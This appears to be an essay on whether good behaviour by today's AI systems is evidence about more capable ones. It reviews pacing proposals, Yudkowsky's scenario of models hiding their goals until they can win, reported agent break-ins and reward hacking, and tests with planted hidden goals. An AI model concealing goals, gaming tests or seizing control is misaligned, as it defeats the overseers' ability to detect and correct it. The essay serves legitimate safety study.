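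In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in September, after deciding that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The plan had three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation that included compulsory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

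Siddiqui reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by companies, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. The players in Ostrom's experiments could discuss their limits with one another, but competition law is one obstacle for companies, since it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help for this reason.

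David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to serve itself. Critics with very different politics share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to end badly, but points out that the company asking for a slowdown is currently winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

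The proposals don't show whether this suspicion is right, because a sincere company and a scheming one would both make them. In the two-team model, each team has a 25% chance of success if both race and a 50% chance if something binds them both to total safety. So a company trapped in such a race has a selfish reason to ask for rules that apply to everyone, and it isn't being hypocritical if it keeps racing until it gets them. A company that wanted to keep its lead would also ask for rules that slow everyone equally.

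The details of a proposal reveal more about a company's motives. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, so they can protect the leader unless the law exempts small companies. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model first delays whichever company has that model, so it can help rivals catch up. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of rule. Anthropic would give better evidence of its motives by supporting a version that made it lose its lead, or by observing the wait itself while its rivals did not.

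Governments also compete over AI. Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China's president, Xi Jinping, but said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His reason, as Condon quotes it, was that "we're leading China by a lot". In the first race model, that would be a reason to slow down, because a team with a big lead can take more precautions without losing the race than a team whose rival is close behind. Someone who wants to stay far ahead forever, rather than win a race that ends, may see it differently.

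Nobody has yet tested the companies' restraint under the conditions that are hardest according to the race argument. OpenAI stopped for eleven days after a public accident, when it had a fault to repair. A harder test would be a pause of several months by a company that had suffered no accident, while a close rival kept going and took its customers.

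## Whether today's systems can test claims about more capable ones

Tests of today's AI systems may not reproduce the conditions that matter most. For example, instrumental convergence gives strong reason to expect a system to seek control only if it is capable enough for the attempt to be worth the risk. If a much weaker system doesn't try, that neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

The difficulty comes from the threshold condition, a scope condition that is met only above some level of capability. Every observation so far may come from below that level. If someone predicts that the ice on a lake will break under a truck, a hundred skaters crossing it safely neither refute nor support the prediction. An engineer can still test it without a truck, by drilling a hole to measure the ice's thickness or driving a small car onto it to see how far it bends.

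### The case against extrapolating from good behaviour

In the 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that expecting the future to resemble the past requires no theory. In it, a spokesperson for an investment scheme points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson calls it empirical to expect the same for the next investors, and calls any doubt mere theorising.

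It takes a theory to get from "this fund paid its past investors" to "it will pay the next ones". An honest fund would have made those payments, but so would a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. Telling them apart requires other knowledge, such as how rarely anybody earns a steady 20% a year. Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists expect next year's electrons to have the same mass as this year's, because electrons have no known parts and nothing else suggests a change. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a fund whose accounts investors can't see, or to an AI system whose inner workings its developers barely understand.

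The dialogue also distinguishes being easy to refute from being likely to be true. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to believe it. The example somewhat understates how well hard-to-refute theories can be tested, though, since a thousand heads in a row would also refute the theory that the coin is fair.

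Yudkowsky imagines AI development in five stages. In the first, models are too simple to have plans of their own. In the second, they begin to talk about bad plans, and companies train them to stop, which also removes the evidence of those plans. In the third, models have more coherent goals but still give themselves away. In the fourth, they know what their developers want to see and show it to them. In the fifth, they calculate that they would win, and act. A fourth-stage model looks just like a good one, so watching it behave well can't show which kind it is.

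"AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a similar scenario. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarises it in a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills everyone. Almost until the end, everything people observed would have encouraged the optimists.

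The idea that a capable system would hide its goals is partly a deduction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sorts common assumptions about AI by what supports them. It cites empirical evidence that current systems have some awareness of their situation. It gives a logical argument for the claim that a misaligned system would conceal its goals until it was confident of winning, since revealing them earlier would put the system at a disadvantage. This argument, too, applies only if the system has a lasting goal, realises that people are watching, and expects a better chance later. A system that misjudges its chances, as Taylor suggested some might, could reveal its goals much too early.

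Some readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue doubted that anyone held the view it criticises, that AI will stay safe simply because it hasn't killed anyone yet. One who reviewed the dialogue later could not find anybody who had argued this in 2024. Another thought the argument had been circulating and had since become less common. Serious opponents have a theory of why good behaviour should continue, and they criticise the evidence for Yudkowsky's theory.

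### The case against arguments that nothing can test

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, and they report that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they think a forecast deserves belief only if it comes from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory of machine learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones.

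Some writers compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspicion of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible motives for sharing them are not generous, but nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie and investment fund examples have the same logical form: the visible behaviour fits both an innocent and a sinister explanation, so the conclusion depends on how common each explanation is. If one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, being offered a plate of cookies doesn't change those odds. If nine in ten funds that report 20% every year are frauds, another punctual payment doesn't change those odds either. We have long experience of coworkers and funds but none of superintelligent systems, so we can't tell from either comparison which case AI resembles.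 That depends on which goals training tends to produce, and the counting argument lacked evidence about training.

Yudkowsky and Soares listed blackmail by a model in a test, cheating on coding tasks, flattery of users and an antisemitic outburst by xAI's Grok as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues also dispute this reading, replying that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. That seems right, and it agrees with the finding that models trained on bad code behaved like familiar villains. The reply is only moderately reassuring, because human drives include wanting power.

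In their essay, Barnett and colleagues make two conflicting complaints about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They say it predicts nothing about present systems, but also that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory does predict such plotting, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The essay's stronger point is about how the theory's defenders respond to surprises. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and said afterwards that their theory had been compatible with both. Musgrave's warning about assumptions that change type under criticism applies here.

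The two sides disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs that can't yet kill everyone, and that the ideas must work the first time on one that can. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle range where, like Microsoft, they can resist control in some ways but can't conquer the world. They argue that developers can find and fix problems in that range, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

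Developers can learn from systems of intermediate capability if those systems show their faults. If the systems learn to hide their faults first, each repair may only teach them to hide better. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both views, since the agents left records that OpenAI could learn from, but OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening.

People who distrust long arguments about AI sometimes appeal to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that we learn what causes what only from experience. He thought nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that gunpowder explodes. In his essay "Of Commerce", he also advised against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset the plan. Steven Pinker made a similar complaint about AI risk in a message reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential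 risk* (2023), describing people who start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

Long chains of reasoning do lose probability quickly. If each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. But a forecast of safety may need several steps as well, and Hume doesn't fully support either side. The advice in "Of Commerce" was about particular practical affairs, and Hume went on to say that reasoning about general subjects can hardly be too subtle, provided it is correct. Hume also showed that no amount of experience proves that the future will resemble the past, and Yudkowsky was making the same point about the fund. The complaint about long chains is most useful as a reason to test each step separately, since an argument about superintelligence may contain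 several steps that researchers can check now.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Whether present evidence counts for a little or a lot is partly arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an argument for danger is right, for example that very capable systems trained by today's methods would try to take control. If a result has probability a when the argument is right and b when it is wrong, the new probability is

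0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b).

The figures in this table are invented, but they are reasonable guesses for someone who takes the threshold seriously.

| Result | Probability if the argument is right | Probability if it is wrong | New probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's systems behave well | 90% | 98% | 28% |
| Today's systems behave badly | 10% | 2% | 68% |
| Bad behaviour doesn't rise with capability | 30% | 80% | 14% |
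| Bad behaviour rises with capability | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Good behaviour by today's systems hardly counts against the argument, because its supporters expected it too. A flat trend in behaviour across systems of different capability counts against it much more, but doesn't refute it. Every system in the comparison might be below the threshold, or the most capable ones might be hiding something. The table therefore lists a 30% chance of a flat trend even if the argument is right.

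Repeating a weak test may add little evidence. Ten good results would lower the 30% to about 15% if they were independent, but a system that can fool one test can probably fool the next nine. A million pleasant conversations may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence of danger. Someone who says that good behaviour is no evidence must think that such behaviour is equally likely whether the argument is right or wrong. The same must hold for bad behaviour, which then can't count in the argument's favour. Treating good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence, as in the table, is consistent only for someone who expects bad behaviour to be rare even if the argument is right.

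Yudkowsky and colleagues recount this year's break-ins by AI agents. How much these should change anyone's confidence in the argument depends on how likely they were if the argument is wrong. OpenAI had told its agents to hack and given many of them impossible tasks, so cheating was likely whether or not the argument is right. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have had a 60% chance of happening if the argument is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. In that case, a 30% probability that the argument is right would rise to 39%. If the attack had only a 10% chance of happening with the argument wrong, the 30% would rise to 72%.

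The attack was consistent with the rival view. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the task properly, among the most plausible future risks. The attack grew out of cheating on a test, so it is a severe case of reward hacking.

### When rival theories predict the same present

If two theories give the same probability to everything anyone has observed, the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. More evidence of the same kind won't help decide between them, and neither will thinking harder about it. For example, one theory might hold that training gives AI systems good habits that will last, and another that it makes them good at appearing well-behaved, but both predict polite, helpful models.

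Astronomers could predict what would happen if an object the size of the Moon hit the Earth, although nobody has seen such a collision, because they agree about gravity. People arguing about AI risk disagree about the underlying mechanism, so the same observation can increase their disagreement. If a new model passes more safety tests than the last one, someone who trusts the training concludes that it is working, while someone who doesn't concludes that the model has got better at recognising tests.

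Accurate forecasts about one part of a theory may provide little evidence for the rest. "AI 2027" predicted both how fast AI would improve and how the world might end. If its capability forecasts come true, that is a good reason to trust it about capabilities. But a forecast that combined the same capability predictions with a good outcome would have been equally accurate so far.

Alexander and Pinker ran into this problem in their public dispute this autumn. In September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, with money on the result. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, partly because an audience vote is a poor way to find the truth, and asked whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". That is a good principle, but it is hard to apply to the disputed claim, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would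 die out. The two would have to agree in advance to bet on some earlier result about which their predictions differ.

### The forecasting record

Some earlier forecasts about AI can now be checked. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents that work in groups. He also correctly predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that AI assistants would be commonplace by 2026.

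The forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, including a Christian one. Neither happened to the extent predicted, and Kokotajlo now says the forecast that AI would shift people's political views was "probably just wrong". Nardo finds the same pattern in "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo also worked on. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies together by the middle of this year, and that has not happened.

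Nardo credits the successful forecasts about capabilities to taking trend lines seriously even when they implied something strange, and says that people predicted misalignment by "conceptual reasoning". The list supports the first claim much better than the second, because it has almost nothing on misalignment apart from a correct forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what they said. It also covers only one forecaster, whom people remember largely because the forecast was good.

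Sceptics have also made predictions, and their record on capabilities is worse. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists occasions from 2019 onwards when Pinker doubted that AI would get much more capable. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker took part in a debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected them to, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do such sums. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

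Alexander concludes that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument that it will stop at any particular point, such as just below human ability. The record supports this and makes it more likely that AI systems will reach whatever threshold the arguments about danger depend on. It doesn't show what they will do once they reach it, because Pinker could have been wrong about how capable AI would become and still be right about what goals it would have.

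The conceptual arguments have a mixed record. Their proponents anticipated some kinds of trouble, such as systems that cheat and look for access nobody gave them. But the arguments were little help in predicting which kind of system would do this or how often. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the proponents also did not expect today's models to be so easy to make friendly.

### Tests that vary the condition

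Trend lines worked for capabilities because researchers had measurements to plot. Testing a threshold claim likewise requires measuring behaviour across systems that differ in the condition the argument depends on.

The obvious way to test how behaviour changes with capability is to train models that differ only in size, using the same data and method, and give them all the same opportunities to misbehave. Comparing each company's newest model with last year's is easier but less informative, because the newer model usually has different safety training as well as more ability, and either might explain an improvement in behaviour.

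The threshold depends on the strength of a system's rivals, so researchers can also weaken the rivals instead of waiting for stronger systems. In a simulated company with careless managers and a crude monitoring program, a current model may be as far ahead of its overseers as a future model would be of real overseers.

Counting how often systems misbehave isn't enough, because misbehaviour can begin at a threshold the tests didn't reach. The delivery system described earlier had a 90% chance of meeting its target, or 95% with control of the budget. If meeting the target is its only goal, taking the budget helps only when the risk of getting caught is below about 5.3%. A researcher who tested it at risks of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would never see it take the budget, but would be wrong to expect the same at 1%.

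A better test would measure how close a system is to acting. Researchers could vary the stated risk in a simulation and find the highest risk at which each model in a series takes the budget. They could then compare that threshold with the risk the model would actually face outside the simulation, which falls as models become more skilled.

| Model | Highest risk it accepts | Risk it would actually run | Takes the budget in real use |
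|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 64% | No |
| 2 | 1% | 32% | No |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | No |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | No |
| 5 (forecast) | 8% | 4% | Yes |

The first four models all behave perfectly in real use, but the trend in the risk they accept is evidence that the fifth may not. Measuring this trend is like measuring how far the ice bends. If the accepted risk stayed near zero as the models became more capable, that would be the reassuring kind of flat trend, which lowered the 30% figure to 14%.

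Extrapolation is safest over short distances. Yudkowsky allows a forecaster to rely on past cases when there is only one sensible set of cases to use and the new case is as similar to those cases as they are to one another. The next model in a carefully made series may meet both conditions, but a superintelligence wouldn't. Researchers could therefore publish a forecast for the next model before training it, check the result, and then forecast the one after. A few successes would justify slightly longer forecasts, but even a long-standing pattern can break, as the one Malthus described did after holding for two and a half centuries.

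A model that recognises the simulation could invalidate the results by pretending to accept no risk. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tests of behaviour can't reveal all the goals a model has learned, and methods for reading those goals from its inner workings don't exist yet. But researchers can measure how good their tests are. One team could secretly train some models to hide a bad goal, and a second team could try to distinguish them from models without that training.

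If the second team found 80% of the hidden goals and wrongly flagged 5% of the models without one, a clean result could lower someone's estimate that a new model was hiding a bad goal from 30% to about 8%. The main weakness is that goals planted on purpose may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, in which case the 80% detection rate would be too high for the new model. The test also has to be repeated for each more capable model, since a method that works on today's models may miss hidden goals in models that are better at deception.

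### Deciding before the evidence is in

Such tests take time, and AI is improving quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are probably true. Science has strict rules about evidence so that people who start with very different opinions can agree on the result, but these rules make it slow. Cotra estimates that it took about eighty years after Arrhenius's calculation for anything like a scientific consensus on global warming to form.

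Cotra is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for those who say that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra thinks a government that relaxed its standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI. But Cotra also thinks strict standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. For example, METR ran an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers. When it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the design no longer worked, because programmers left the study or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their usual work without AI.

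Events have nevertheless settled some old arguments. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have now done all three. Cotra hopes researchers can agree "at the speed of AI" on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

A decision about AI risk doesn't have to wait until these claims can be tested. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. It leaves open which precautions to take, which is the harder question because a 1% risk can justify a research programme much more easily than a worldwide halt.

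The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons similarly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without knowing how worried to be. If mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers says he dismissed the danger for years with what he calls layer-1 arguments, the ones that first come to mind. Informed people have answers to those arguments, critics have answers to the answers, and so on. Knowing the answers is a reason not to dismiss the danger quickly, but a debate can go through many layers without anyone collecting a new observation.

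Nobody can measure a 0.1-point reduction in risk, or the risk itself. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of their exchange. Pinker's phrase fairly describes many estimates, but anyone who rejects a precaution is still treating the risk as too small to justify the precaution, even if they give no number. Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, which suggests that their disagreement about the odds matters more for some policies than for others.

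Suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe is certain if the argument in the earlier example is right and impossible if it is wrong, and that a long pause would halve the risk. Suppose also that people would accept the pause only if it removed at least 10 percentage points of risk. If the argument has a 30% chance of being right, the pause removes 15 points and is worthwhile. After another round of good behaviour it removes 14 points and is still worthwhile. After convincing evidence that bad behaviour stays flat as capability rises, it removes only 7, and developers could reasonably go ahead. If bad behaviour turned out to rise with capability, the pause would remove 30 points, and a much more burdensome one would be worth considering.
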